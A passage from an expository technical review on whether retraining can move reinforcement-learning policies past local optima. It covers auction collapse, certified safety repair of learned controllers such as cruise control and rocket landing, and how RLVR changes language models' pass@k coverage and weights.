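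Wang and colleagues also prove that, for a single state, a policy whose spread is positive and adjustable is never at a strict local maximum. Such a policy can still end up at a bad local optimum. At the top of a low hill, it can raise its return by narrowing its spread until its actions are no longer random, and it is then stuck there. With many states, even this limited guarantee no longer holds, because improvements in different states can cancel out.

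### Zero collapse

Training can also eliminate the information it depends on. *Zero Collapse* (Kumar, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald, 2026) describes this in a repeated auction where the highest bidder wins and pays its bid. The best bid is just above the competitor's, and a losing bid earns nothing, so the most profitable policies lie next to a sudden drop in profit.

For example, suppose a policy bids in an auction for an item worth 10, the competitor always bids 5, and the policy draws its bids from a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.5. The best mean is about 5.85, where the policy earns 3.9 on average. If an oversized update moves the mean down to 3, the policy wins about once in 32,000 bids. The exact gradient still points towards higher bids, so the policy is not at a local optimum. But fewer than 1% of 250-bid batches contain a win, and plain REINFORCE doesn't change the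 policy when every reward is zero.

In the experiments, each episode had five auctions, and the policy began with bids around 10, well above the threshold. One method tested was actor-critic, which trains a second network to estimate future rewards. With one step size, its reward rose in all three runs and then fell to almost nothing for the rest of the 500 rounds. REINFORCE collapsed early at its smallest step size. When Kumar and colleagues limited the length of each update, REINFORCE kept a high reward in every run, but some actor-critic runs still collapsed.

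Kumar and colleagues examined the value estimates near one such collapse. The true value of continuing was about 10 for bids just below the threshold and 15 for bids just above it, but the estimates were about 0 and −5. The policy was therefore learning to prefer losing bids, and shorter steps would only have slowed that process.

The evidence is limited to one simulated auction, very small networks and three runs per setting. Part of the effect may also come from the network design, because the versions that collapsed used a rectified output unit, which can become inactive. Replacing it with a smooth function prevented collapse in the matched comparison. Lost samples and an inactive unit are different faults, but both fall under the third position because in both cases better bids remain close to the current ones.

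### When the picture fails to predict learning

In *Investigating the Impact of Action Representations in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Schneider, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) tested whether landscape plots explain which policies learn well. They trained simulated robots with PPO and varied whether the network's output controlled the torque, speed or position of each joint.

For a robot arm that reaches for a target, the plots seemed to match how well policies learned. Policies using torque control learned poorly, and the loss that PPO minimises had a rugged surface with many local optima. For a walking robot, the surfaces for two kinds of control looked very similar, yet policies using torque control learned much better. The surface of PPO's loss also looked very different from the surface of the return, so one may be rugged when the other is not.

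They also compared the gradients used in training with a near-exact gradient estimated from ten million samples. On the reaching task, the versions that learned better had less accurate gradients. Increasing the batch from 64 samples to 100,000 helped speed and position control, but torque control still performed poorly, so sampling noise wasn't its main obstacle. A rugged landscape remains a plausible cause, though changing the controls also changes how the arm explores.

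### Measurements that would separate the three positions

Most of these experiments measured policies during or after ordinary training. A test of the three positions should start at weights where retraining has stalled. The check that needs the least computation is to estimate the gradient there from a very large sample of episodes, including some that begin in the states where the policy fails. A clear upward slope would mean that the search was no longer collecting informative samples or was taking steps of the wrong length.

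If the slope is close to zero, the next step is to look for upward curvature, which can be found without relying on lucky random slices. One can shift the weights slightly in a random direction, record how the gradient changes, use that change as the next direction, and repeat. In the example with ten upward directions among a million, each repetition strengthens those ten a hundredfold relative to the others, so after two repetitions the direction lies almost entirely among them. Real gradient estimates are noisy, so the method would need large samples. Language-model researchers have also begun to examine curvature. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) cites work by Liang, Song and colleagues that analyzes fine-tuning in terms of variance and curvature.

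Finding no upward curvature would suggest that the weights are at a local optimum, and copying the behaviour into a fresh network could then show whether the behaviour is stuck as well. These tests would not show whether a separate, higher peak exists. A natural test for that is to take a better policy from another training run and measure the return along the straight line between the two sets of weights.

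A dip in the return along that line is weak evidence of separated peaks, because a dip can also appear between two networks that behave identically. Suppose a network's first unit responds to the gap and its second responds to speed, and their outgoing weights are equal and opposite, so that the first adds to the output and the second subtracts from it. A network with the same two units in the opposite order behaves identically, but halfway between the two networks the outgoing weights average to zero and the output is zero for every input. Researchers would have to match up the units first and then search for curved paths as well. If the return still dipped on every path they found, that would support separated peaks. A path without a dip would rule out separated peaks for that pair of policies, although a gradient search might still not find the path, as with the connected sets of Zeng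 and colleagues.

For a safety problem, these measurements should include the failure rate as well as the return, and should use many more episodes. At 200,000 time steps per grid point and 1,000 steps per episode, each point represents only 200 episodes, usually too few to reveal a crash that happens once in 10,000 episodes.

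## Whether retraining makes an unsafe controller safe

Maximizing expected return and making a controller safe are separate goals. Expected return averages over episodes, so gains in many can outweigh crashes in a few. A safety requirement applies to every starting state the controller may face, and a single crash violates it.

### When the best policy is unsafe

Suppose a delivery robot has two routes. The fast one earns 10 but leads to a collision on 1% of trips, with a penalty of 100, so its average return is 10 − 0.01·100 = 9. The slow one earns 8 and never leads to a collision. The fast route is the global optimum, so a search that finds the optimum ends with an unsafe policy. The search ends with a safe policy only if it gets stuck on the slow route.

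Raising the penalty above 200 makes the slow route better. In general, the penalty has to exceed the extra reward divided by the collision probability, so a route with one collision in 10,000 trips would need a penalty above 20,000. Penalties this large make learning from samples harder. At 20,000, the return of a single trip has a standard deviation of about 200, so the robot would need about 40,000 trips to estimate the route's average return to within about 1.

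Rare crashes barely lower the average return, so a fully trained policy may still cause them. Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta, in *Counterexample Guided RL Policy Refinement Using Bayesian Optimization*, add that training may have omitted some conditions the policy later meets. They also warn that a small penalty encourages hazardous behaviour, while a large one diverts the policy from its task.

### What testing can rule out

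If a policy violates a safety rule in a fraction p of episodes, the probability of seeing no violations in 1,000 episodes is (1 − p)^1000, which is about 0.05 for p = 0.003. So 1,000 clean episodes show only that the violation rate is below about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. Showing that it is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean episodes. The count starts again after every round of retraining, because the policy has changed, and the result only holds for starting states drawn as they were in the test.

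Formal verification works with sets of states instead of sampled episodes. The verifier starts with a box that contains many possible starting states. It then computes a larger box guaranteed to contain every state the system could reach by the next control step, and repeats this for as many steps as needed. If no box contains an unsafe state, the controller is *certified safe* for that many steps. Because the boxes usually include some states the system can't reach, the verifier may warn of a crash that could never happen, but it won't miss a real one if its model of the system is correct.

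Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, applied both kinds of check to a simulated car that steers around two obstacles. The car completed 1,000 sampled episodes without a violation, but the verifier found a possible violation at the third time step. Sampling could have missed a real failure, or the verifier's oversized boxes could have produced a false alarm.

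### Verify, retrain, verify again

*Counterexample-guided repair* combines verification with retraining. The verifier searches for a *counterexample*, an input on which the network breaks the rule. Retraining then removes that failure, and the verifier searches for another. Each round of retraining must correct the network's behavior on all the counterexamples found so far.

Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, analysed whether this loop ever ends. They describe repair as the problem

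minimise ℓ(θ), subject to m(x, θ) ≥ 0 for every input x in X

where ℓ(θ) measures how badly the network does its ordinary job and m(x, θ) is a safety margin, which is negative when the network breaks the rule on input x. The set X usually contains infinitely many inputs, whereas the list of counterexamples is always finite. If the loop ends, the verifier has found no remaining violation, and Boetius and colleagues prove that the network also solves the full problem, at least locally.

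Whether the loop of verification and repair ends can depend on which counterexample the verifier returns. Take a model with one weight, θ, whose output is θ − x for inputs x between 0 and 1. The output must never be negative, and the repair should keep θ as close to 0 as possible, so the right answer is θ = 1. A verifier that returns the worst violation returns x = 1 first, and one repair is enough. A verifier that returns any violation might return 1/6, then 1/4, then 3/10, and so on towards 1/2. Each repair raises θ only as far as the latest counterexample, so θ never passes 1/2 and the loop never ends.

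If the verifier always returns a worst violation, the loop ends for linear models whose inputs lie in a region bounded by flat faces, because a worst violation can always be found at one of the region's finitely many corners. A similar argument covers single neurons. Boetius and colleagues constructed a small network with an unbounded set of inputs for which the loop can run forever. They leave open whether the loop always ends for neural networks with bounded inputs, the case that matters most for controllers. Kresse and colleagues cite this work when they write that counterexample-guided fine-tuning is not guaranteed to terminate. That is correct, but nobody has shown that the loop can fail to end for neural networks with bounded inputs.

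When Boetius and colleagues repaired image-recognition and aircraft-control networks, using a verifier that stops at the first violation caused no apparent problems. Repairs usually finished sooner than with a verifier that searched for the worst violation, although they often took more rounds.

The analysis also assumes that every round of retraining removes the listed failures. A bad local optimum could prevent this in a neural network, but retraining can fail without one. Boetius and colleagues tried to repair 100 linear models used for database lookup, a convex problem with no bad local optima. An exact solver produced a valid model in 72% of cases, while SpecRepair, which trains under constraints with a gradient method, did so in 58%. Slow or inexact optimisation is a more likely cause of that gap than a bad local optimum.

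For a reinforcement learning policy, the safety margin is harder to compute because it depends on everything that happens after the policy acts. *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* defines it as the smallest margin at any point in the episode. Evaluating it requires a simulation, and its gradient can explode because the same network acts again at every step. The paper therefore proposes training a second network, a *safety critic*, to predict the margin, and repairing the critic whenever it fails to recognise a counterexample.

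Retraining can also cycle, because the critic may forget the original failures after the policy changes, and the policy may then return to its original weights. Keeping the old unsafe episodes in the critic's training data prevents this. The paper proposes the algorithm without testing it.

### Gradient repairs guided by failures

In *Neural Network Repair with Reachability Analysis*, Yang, Yamaguchi and colleagues used the loop to repair a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Each network receives five measurements of the positions and motion of two aircraft and scores five possible manoeuvres. Thirty-five of the networks violated at least one safety rule. The verifier computed the exact regions of input space where each network broke a rule, and gradient training then moved the outputs at the corners of those regions towards the nearest permitted output.

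All 35 repairs succeeded. On average, the repaired networks agreed with the originals on 99.74% of test inputs, and the lowest agreement was 98.66%. Most repairs took a minute or two, but the two networks with rules covering large input regions took one and two hours. The networks all imitate a table of recommended manoeuvres, so the correct outputs were known and the repairs did not require learning from reward.

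Yang and colleagues also repaired a reinforcement learning policy that lands a rocket on a floating platform. When the rocket tilts by 6 to 20 degrees and is still turning the same way, the policy must counter the tilt with the main engine's angle or the side thrusters. In each round, the method starts episodes from the corners of the regions where the policy breaks this rule. Each time the policy breaks the rule again, it receives a penalty equal to the lowest reward in its original training. The policy learns from a mixture of these episodes and its old experience.

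Yang and colleagues repaired three unsafe policies five times each. All 15 attempts succeeded within two to six rounds, so the starting weights did not prevent repair in any of these runs. Average reward over 1,000 test episodes rose in 11 cases, by up to 8.8%, and fell in four. They call the losses trivial, although the largest was 16.5%. Even after a successful repair, the certificate covers only the action in each listed state, so it doesn't prove that the rocket lands safely.

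Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta test a policy over whole episodes to find violations of a safety rule. For a lunar lander, the rule might forbid a steep tilt below 5 metres. Their method builds a statistical model of how the safety margin depends on uncertain conditions, such as where the episode starts, and uses the model to choose the next test. It then trains a separate policy to act correctly from just before the first violation, and updates the original policy towards those corrected actions using a modified form of PPO.

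The researchers considered letting the second policy override the first near a failure, but decided against it because the combined policy might get less reward and differ too much from the original. They wanted a policy that was safer than before with nearly the same reward. But the method finds failures by testing, so it cannot show that none remain.

*Improving Policy Optimization via ε-Retrain* restarts episodes near past violations during training. It merges similar areas into one region and gradually reduces the share of episodes that start in these regions, because a poor choice of starting states can lead the search to a local optimum. The paper reports better performance across simulated robots, power networks and navigation. For navigation, it also uses verification to measure how much of the collision-prone regions remains unsafe, but this is weaker than certifying that no crash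 can occur.

### 200,000 more steps of training

Kresse and colleagues tested further training against a requirement that covers whole episodes. Their main task was adaptive cruise control, in which a car approaches a lead car moving at constant speed. The controller receives the gap and the relative speed, and every 0.1 seconds it chooses a relative acceleration between −100 and 100 metres per second squared. The maximum is about ten times the acceleration of gravity, far beyond what a real car can do, but it makes the limits of safe behaviour easy to calculate.

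When a car closes on another at v metres per second, the gap shrinks by v²/200 metres before full braking equalises their speeds. At 60 metres per second that is 18 metres, so a car with a gap of 17 metres can't avoid a crash. The *losing set* contains all states where a crash is unavoidable or has already happened. A controller is safe if it keeps the car out of this set whenever the car starts outside it.

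To compare against further training, they took an existing PPO controller that crashed in 12.7% of test episodes and retrained it five times, for 200,000 steps each, using a reward adapted from a method called STLGym. At each step, the reward was the smallest gap so far in the episode, divided by 100. One episode in ten began close to the losing set.

None of the five runs produced a controller that passed every test. Each run was tested at ten points during training, from starting states just outside the losing set, and there were crashes at all ten. Some runs also lost much of the original reward for smooth driving, which is less surprising than the crashes because the new reward did not include smoothness.

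The new reward did favour safety, because braking fully whenever the cars are closing gives the largest minimum gap and avoids every avoidable crash. But slightly weaker braking earns almost as much. Suppose the car closes at 40 metres per second from a distance of 8.2 metres. Full braking takes 8 metres and leaves a gap of 0.2 metres. Braking at 95% of full strength takes about 8.4 metres and causes a crash. The minimum gaps differ by about 0.4 metres, or 0.004 in reward per step, while a policy can earn close to 1 per step from an easy start. A policy can therefore achieve nearly the best return and still crash from the most difficult starts.

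The runs were also short. A crash-free episode lasts about 400 steps, so 200,000 steps amount to roughly 500 full episodes, with perhaps 50 difficult starts among them. Runs with many early crashes would contain more of both. The search therefore had little information about the states that decided the test, whether or not a local optimum also hindered it.

### Fine-tuning with the right answers

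Gradient training did produce certified controllers when Kresse and colleagues supplied the exact losing set. A verifier found states where the controller's next action would enter that set. The researchers then trained the network to brake fully in those states while keeping its old actions in 100,000 safe examples, and repeated this until the verifier found no more failures.

They applied this *supervised fine-tuning* to a standard network of rectified linear units (ReLU) and to a *differentiable weightless controller*, which learns by gradient descent but can run as a circuit of simple logical operations. They compared the results with those of their own method, ReachECO, which adds patches to the circuit and leaves its learned parameters unchanged. "States changed" counts the states where the action differs by more than a millionth, and the mean change is on a scale where actions run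 from −1 to 1.

| Repair method | Controller | Safety information | Certified | States changed | Mean change in action | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO | Circuit | Losing set | Yes | 8.2% | 0.036 | 2 s |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Circuit | Losing set | Yes | 96.9% | 0.324 | 25 s |
| Supervised fine-tuning | ReLU | Losing set | Yes | 47.8% | 0.036 | 1,760 s |
| ReachECO | Circuit | Crash states only | Yes | 12.6% | 0.057 | 19 s |
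| STLGym | ReLU | Crash states only | No | 41.4% | 0.151 | 47 s |

On the circuits, fine-tuning changed the action in nearly every state, and the average change was nine times as large as with the patches. On the ReLU network, fine-tuning changed the action in far more states than ReachECO did on the circuits, but the average change was the same. Changing a shared weight in a ReLU network affects its output in many states. Many of those changes must have been tiny, and the threshold of one millionth includes differences too small for a driver to notice.

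REASSURE, another patching method, changed only 1.2% of states on a ReLU network, with a mean change of 0.003. Kresse and colleagues could not certify the result, because their verifier doesn't support the patched network's structure. Before patching, the network was also safer than the circuits, so it needed less repair.

Fine-tuning succeeded, which shows that gradient descent can reach a safe controller from unsafe weights. The networks could represent safe behaviour and had not lost the ability to learn it. But fine-tuning used a different objective, with a correct action given for each failing state, so the expected return may not have risen steadily along the way. The original weights could still have been at a local optimum of the return.

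### Patching a controller without changing its weights

ReachECO relies on the circuit dividing each input into intervals, which splits the state space into a grid of cells. The controller takes the same action everywhere within a cell, so a repair can change the action in one cell without affecting any other.

Finding the right cell is the difficult part, because the mistake may come well before the crash. Suppose the car keeps closing at 60 metres per second, and the gap shrinks from 23 metres to 17, 11 and 5 before the car crashes. Full braking takes 18 metres, so braking at 17 metres is too late. The repair has to change the action at 23 metres, four steps before the crash.

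ReachECO finds such changes as follows:

1. It follows boxes of states forward under the current controller until one might reach an unsafe state.
2. It tries other actions from that box. If none avoids the violation, it moves back one control step and looks for a sequence of actions that stays safe for one step longer.
3. It records the safe sequences it finds as constraints, and chooses one action per cell that satisfies them all while staying close to the original controller.
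4. It verifies the new controller, starting from the earliest step that the change could affect.

Two constraints may require different actions in the same cell. When no choice satisfies both, the method looks for an earlier change that avoids the conflict. It also records states from which it has proved that every action fails, so it doesn't search them again. For starting gaps of up to 30 metres, this record cut the average repair time from 163 seconds to 29, and supplying the exact losing set cut it to 3 seconds.

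The finished patch adds a stored correction to the circuit's output in each repaired cell and zero everywhere else. All five cruise-control circuits passed verification for an unlimited number of steps, from starting states covering about 96% of the part of the safe region where the gap between the cars is shrinking and under 100 metres.

Kresse and colleagues prove that any controller the method returns is certified safe. They also prove that the method always finishes, with either a controller or the answer "unknown". If it searches every action, and some assignment of actions to cells passes the verifier's test, they prove that it finds a safe one.

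These results depend on a correct model of the system and on boxes that contain every state it can reach. The last two also assume that the solver always finds a compatible set of actions when one exists. Kresse and colleagues describe the search over every action as largely aspirational. For cruise control, they tried 11 actions in the smaller problem. Searching 11 actions was too slow with gaps of up to 100 metres and no information about the losing set, so they allowed only full braking as a repair. This works when braking is always the right emergency response, but a car that has to steer around an obstacle needs more options.

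Patching avoids local optima in weight space because it doesn't search there. But finding the smallest repair is NP-complete, even in simple games with finitely many states. ReachECO therefore limits the time it spends reducing the changes. When time runs out, the repair is safe but may be larger than necessary.

The method also becomes harder to use as the number of state variables grows. Cruise control has two, and the other tasks, a car with obstacles and a spacecraft that docks with another, have four each. With 161 thresholds per variable, the docking controller has about 690 million cells, and ten variables divided as finely would give about 10²². The method examines only cells that the system might reach, but Kresse and colleagues still name higher-dimensional systems as the most important remaining challenge.

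In the docking task, all three controllers passed verification after a repair step that changed five cells in one controller, none in another and 3,309 in the last. Before the repair, the last controller was safe in only 75.9% of test episodes from the required starting region. Its average reward rose slightly after the repair, from 3.00 to 3.06.

### Whether local optima caused the failures

Before repair, the five cruise-control circuits crashed in 12% to 33% of test episodes, and their average reward was 2,434. After repair with the exact losing set, no circuit crashed in any of its 1,000 test episodes. The average reward also rose to 3,861, so the original training had stopped well short of the best return.

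The reward did not cause the unsafe behaviour, unlike in the example of the two routes. The controller earned up to 10 per step, minus 10 times the strength of its braking or acceleration. Stopping the approach from a closing speed of 60 metres per second takes six steps of full braking, which reduces the total reward by about 60. A crash brought a penalty of 2,000 and ended the episode, so the best policy under this reward would avoid almost every avoidable crash.

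A local optimum could explain why training stopped where it did, but Kresse and colleagues did not measure the gradient there. There is some reason to expect it was not zero. If starting gaps and speeds vary continuously, some crashes happen by a very small margin, and braking slightly harder would prevent them. Each avoided crash would gain more than 2,000 points, while the extra braking would lose a few points in other episodes. This argument is less certain for the circuits, whose actions change in small jumps.

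The training schedule is a simpler explanation. The original controllers also trained for only 200,000 steps, in fewer than 100 batches of 2,048 steps, each containing around five full episodes. The step size also shrank during training, so the search would have slowed even with a clear gradient to follow.

STLGym's results are hard to explain by a local optimum fixed by the starting weights. All five runs began from the same controller, but their rewards and crash rates differed, and rose and fell during training. Sampling noise could have sent the runs to five different local optima, but they were still changing, so they had not clearly settled at any. Large swings could also come from update steps that were too long, such as ones that carry a policy over a cliff in the return landscape.

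The comparison has other weaknesses as evidence about retraining in general. Kresse and colleagues tested their own repair method and built the competing procedures themselves. STLGym used a different kind of network from ReachECO and was given less information than supervised fine-tuning. Kresse and colleagues also did not try training for longer with the original reward, or starting most episodes close to the losing set.

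Those would be the most useful experiments to add. In the rocket task, Yang and colleagues concentrated training on failing states and penalised each violation directly. Every repair succeeded, though only for rules about single actions. If the same approach produced a certified cruise controller, a poor training signal would probably be the main cause of STLGym's failure. If the runs still stalled even with many difficult starts, and the gradient was close to zero, a local optimum would become the more likely explanation.

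## Whether reinforcement learning moves a language model away from inherited behaviour

A language model is also a policy. Its state is the prompt plus everything it has written so far, and its action is the next *token*, a word or part of a word. The network assigns a probability to every possible token, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Training on large amounts of text produces a *base model*, which is the starting policy for reinforcement learning.

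*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) retrains the model on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes an answer, and the checker returns 1 if the final result is right or the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. The expected return J(θ) is then the average probability of a correct answer.

Language models come close to the conditions under which bad local optima disappear. The model sees the whole text so far, so it doesn't confuse two situations the way a driving policy confuses dry and icy roads. If it could also set its probabilities freely after every text, J(θ) would be linear in the probabilities of whole answers and would have no bad local optimum. But a real network shares its weights across all texts, so improving one answer may worsen another. Even a policy that could set its probabilities freely would be slow to raise the probability of an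 answer it almost never gives.

### When every answer earns the same reward

*Group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), a widely used method for RLVR, samples several answers to the same problem and compares them with each other. In the notation of Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone*, answer i has the advantage

A_i = (r_i − μ)/(σ + δ)

where r_i is its reward, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and δ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If two answers out of eight are right, μ is 0.25 and σ is 0.43. Each right answer then has an advantage of about 1.73, and each wrong one about −0.58.

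If all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the problem contributes nothing to the gradient. The same happens if all eight are right. All eight answers are wrong 66% of the time for a problem with a 5% success rate, and 99% of the time for one with a 0.1% success rate.

The zero comes from subtracting the group's mean. With rewards of +1 and −1 and no subtraction, an update on a group of eight wrong answers still lowers their probability and so raises the probability of other answers, but it contains no information about which of those are right.

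### Counting what a model can solve

Researchers measure what a model can solve with *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is right. For a problem with success probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a pass@1 of 5% and a pass@64 of 96%.

Two models' ranking on pass@k can change with k. Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each problem in a test on any one attempt. After retraining, it has an 80% chance on each of 60% of the problems and never solves the rest. Retraining raises pass@1 from 5% to 48% but lowers pass@64 from 96% to 60%. The base model scores higher from k = 18 onwards.

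In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested models on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The retrained models did better than their base models with one attempt, but the base models overtook them at tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science questions, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9% ahead at 128 attempts. In another experiment, retraining raised the share of training problems solved in one attempt from 26.1% to 42.5%, but lowered the share solved within 256 attempts.

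Lucky guesses could inflate pass@k, since a model may reach the right number by faulty reasoning. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems that the models had solved. In a set of school arithmetic problems, the base model had at least one solution that was valid throughout for 24 of the 25 such problems it had solved. The retrained model had valid solutions for 23 out of 25. Guessing therefore doesn't explain the base model's broad coverage on that set.

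Yue and colleagues conclude that the retrained models' abilities come from the base model and stay within its limits. Part of their evidence is that the base model assigns high probability to the retrained model's solutions, though they tested this on only two problems.

### Whether the training adds anything new

A language model gives every possible answer some positive probability, so training cannot produce a correct answer that was strictly impossible before. The practical question is whether training can make an answer common when it was too rare to find by sampling. Whether a problem appears unsolvable also depends on how many answers are sampled. For example, a problem that the base model solves once in 1,000 tries will look unsolvable in 77% of tests with 256 samples.

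Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, used much larger samples, usually between 1,000 and 16,000 answers per question, and recorded which questions each model solved at least once. One retrained model, ProRL-1.5B-v2, came from an unusually long training run designed to keep exploration going. Out of 3,404 questions, it solved 48 that its starting model had missed but failed on 175 that the starting model had solved.

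Sampling noise can't account for that difference, because an unchanged model tested twice would appear to gain and lose about the same number of questions on average. But the retrained model could lose more questions than it could gain, since the starting model had solved 2,563 and left only 841 unsolved. It lost 6.8% of the solved questions and gained 5.7% of the unsolved ones. In mathematics alone, it lost 4.4% and gained 6.6%. The net loss therefore doesn't show that training rarely enables a model to solve new questions.

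Results also varied by task. On a hard graph-colouring task, an earlier version of the model was right 96% of the time with one attempt, compared with 12% for the starting model, and both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a task about counting animals' legs, the retrained model scored 28% with one attempt, compared with 4% for the starting model, but with 1,024 attempts it scored 30%, compared with 40%. On three other tasks, it stayed ahead up to the largest number of attempts. *From Base Rollouts to RL Reasoning* (2026) likewise cites evidence that prolonged training can enable a model to solve tasks that the base model fails even with many attempts, and concludes that the sharpening account holds only for the training methods and durations that researchers have tested.

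Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that a falling pass@256 is a poor test of whether a model has learned anything new. If p is the probability that a single answer is correct, the slope of pass@k with respect to p is k(1 − p)^(k−1). For k = 256, this slope is 256 at p = 0 but less than a trillionth at p = 1/8. So if one of eight training answers is right, further training on that problem can hardly raise pass@256, but it still concentrates probability on the answers the model already prefers.

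In the main experiment, training from the fifth to the twentieth pass through the data raised pass@1 on two hard benchmarks only from 37.3% to 37.7%, but lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%. Stopping early would have avoided most of that loss. When training instead used only problems where all eight answers were wrong, with rewards of +1 and −1, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

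They overstate one step of the argument, because a single success in eight tries doesn't guarantee that a problem's pass@256 is close to 100%. If each try succeeds with probability 0.002, 1.6% of groups of eight contain a success, but pass@256 is only 40%. Their experiment doesn't depend on this step, though, and it shows that the choice of training problems can determine whether coverage grows or shrinks. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) similarly reports that a curriculum built around the limits of the model's ability raised pass@256 above the base model's, whereas ordinary RLVR raised it little or lowered it.

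### Training at the edge of competence

The content of a commercial model's training text is largely unknown, so nobody can be sure which skills the base model already had. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by training small models from scratch on artificial arithmetic problems with only 2 to 10 operations. They then applied GRPO to problems from one of four difficulty ranges and counted a solution as correct only if every step was right.

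On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128, which was already close to its maximum. On longer problems, pass@128 rose by up to 42% when the model was trained on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could occasionally solve. This training also helped with problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost always failed. Training on problems with 17 to 20 operations didn't bring comparable gains.

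These results explain much of the disagreement. Yue and colleagues tested mathematics and programming, which base models have already been trained on extensively, and a test on which the base model scores near the maximum leaves little room to show improvement. However, the models behind these results had only 100 million parameters, and real problems aren't sorted by number of operations.

Problems of intermediate difficulty help because training on them can raise a model's success rate on harder ones. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability 0.5. It then solves a 10-step problem about once in 1,000 tries and a 20-step problem about once in a million, so sampling almost never produces a solution to a 20-step problem. If training on shorter problems raises the accuracy of each step to 0.95, the model solves 36% of the 20-step problems without having trained on any.

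Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, prove a version of this for a simplified one-layer network. Beyond a critical problem length, the gradient at a nearly random policy is exponentially small. If the training problems increase smoothly in difficulty, progress on easier problems carries over to slightly harder ones. If there are large gaps in difficulty, the reward plateaus for a long time and then jumps.

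### Helping the model find rare answers

If learning has stalled because the model samples too few successful answers, helping it find them should restart learning. A model that gives a particular answer with probability p needs an average of 1/p samples to produce it once, so a hint that raises p from 0.001 to 0.05 cuts the average from 1,000 samples to 20.

Lee and colleagues added a short strategy hint, such as the name of a theorem, to many of the training prompts. They also trained the model to reproduce the successful solutions without the hint. With eight answers per problem, their method averaged 48.9% accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 45.4% for GRPO. GRPO reached 48.7% with 32 answers per problem but fell to 45.1% with 64, so sampling more answers does not reliably replace the hints and the added training.

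Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026), in *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*, began training with two solved examples before half of the prompts, then gradually reduced that share to zero. They tested the method on Q, a financial-database programming language that rarely appears in training text. The starting model solved none of the test problems. Ordinary GRPO raised its success rate to 5.0%, and GRPO with the temporary examples raised it to 26.3%, although the test prompts contained no examples.

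Ordinary GRPO had therefore stopped far short of what the same network could learn. A shortage of successful samples is the most natural explanation, but the examples also supplied outside knowledge and changed the training objective. The experiment can't rule out a local optimum, because expected reward under the original prompts may not have risen steadily on the way to the better policy. The method also fails on some tasks. With a different algorithm, RLOO, adding the examples reduced the success rate on matrix manipulation from 8.7% to 1.7%.

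Supervised training provides another comparison. Wu, Xuan and colleagues trained the same base model on the same mathematics dataset in two ways, by imitating solutions and by DAPO, a variant of GRPO. On Minerva, they measured these success rates:

| Model | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | 63.2% |
| Imitation of solutions | 36.0% | 66.9% |
| DAPO | 40.8% | 55.2% |

Training from the base model's weights could therefore have produced wider coverage. DAPO traded some of that coverage for reliability, which is unsurprising because its reward depends only on the average success of single answers.

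### How far the weights move

Several researchers have noticed that reinforcement learning changes relatively few of a language model's weights. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity Curse*, compared published models with their starting models and counted a weight as unchanged if it had moved by less than 0.00001. Between 47% and 86% of the weights were unchanged in seven models retrained by reinforcement learning, compared with 2% to 60% in six models trained by imitation.

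Part of this difference comes from the number format. These models store weights in bfloat16, which keeps only two or three significant digits. A weight near 0.02 can change only in steps of about 0.00012, so an update of 0.00005 is rounded away. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) repeated its training in a more precise format, and the models performed just as well but the sparsity disappeared. Reinforcement learning seems to make small updates, but the unchanged weights are not evidence that the search was confined to a small part of the network.

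Wu, Li and colleagues also found that pairs of models retrained from the same starting weights moved in nearly perpendicular directions. They suggest that each run found a different shortcut. The evidence is ambiguous because any two unrelated directions in a space of billions of weights are almost perpendicular, so updates dominated by sampling noise would look the same.

Merging two such 7-billion-parameter models gave an accuracy on school arithmetic below the average of the two, whereas merging a pair trained by imitation improved accuracy. The drop could mean that a valley separates the two retrained models, but there need be no valley if the merged model is still better than the weaker of the two. Because both models started from the same point, the drop is less likely to be due merely to the two networks containing the same units in a different order.

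### How far the behaviour moves

Two models with very different weights can behave alike, so Shenfeld and colleagues also compared outputs, using the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. This is the average logarithm of the ratio between two models' probabilities for the same answer, and it is zero if the models behave identically. They trained language models on mathematics, science questions and tool use, with no penalty for moving away from the base model. Reinforcement learning performed as well as imitation on the new task but diverged much less from the base model, and it did less damage to other skills.

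The divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification task and 71% in the language models. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker correlation, 0.52 across its models and datasets, or about 27% of the variation.

Shenfeld and colleagues explain the small divergence with a theorem. If rewards are 0 or 1 and the set of possible policies meets certain conditions, training converges to the policy closest to the base model among those that always succeed. Suppose a base model gives correct answer A with probability 0.06, correct answer B with probability 0.02, and wrong answers the rest of the time. The closest policy that always succeeds gives A 75% of the time and B 25%, keeping their original ratio. Its divergence from the base model is 2.5, compared with 2.8 for always giving A and 3.9 for always giving B.

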